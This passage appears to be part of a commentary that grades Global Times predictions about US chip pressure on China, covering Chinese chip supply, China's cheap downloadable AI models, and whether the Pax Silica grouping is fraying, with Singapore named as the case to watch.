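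**The prediction that pressure would speed up Chinese alternatives is partly right, but not because of the letter.** Global Times treated chips and models as one story, which doesn't quite fit either. American pressure has clearly pushed China to build its own chips, but the supply is still far too small. China has become a leading supplier of models to the world, mainly by offering good ones at low prices and letting people download them.

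**The prediction that the US will isolate itself has been wrong so far.** No member is known to have left Pax Silica, and ten governments agreed in November to work together more closely. The commentary set no date, so the prediction could still come true. An early sign of that would be a second government joining both groupings and keeping its access to American chips, and Singapore is the one to watch.
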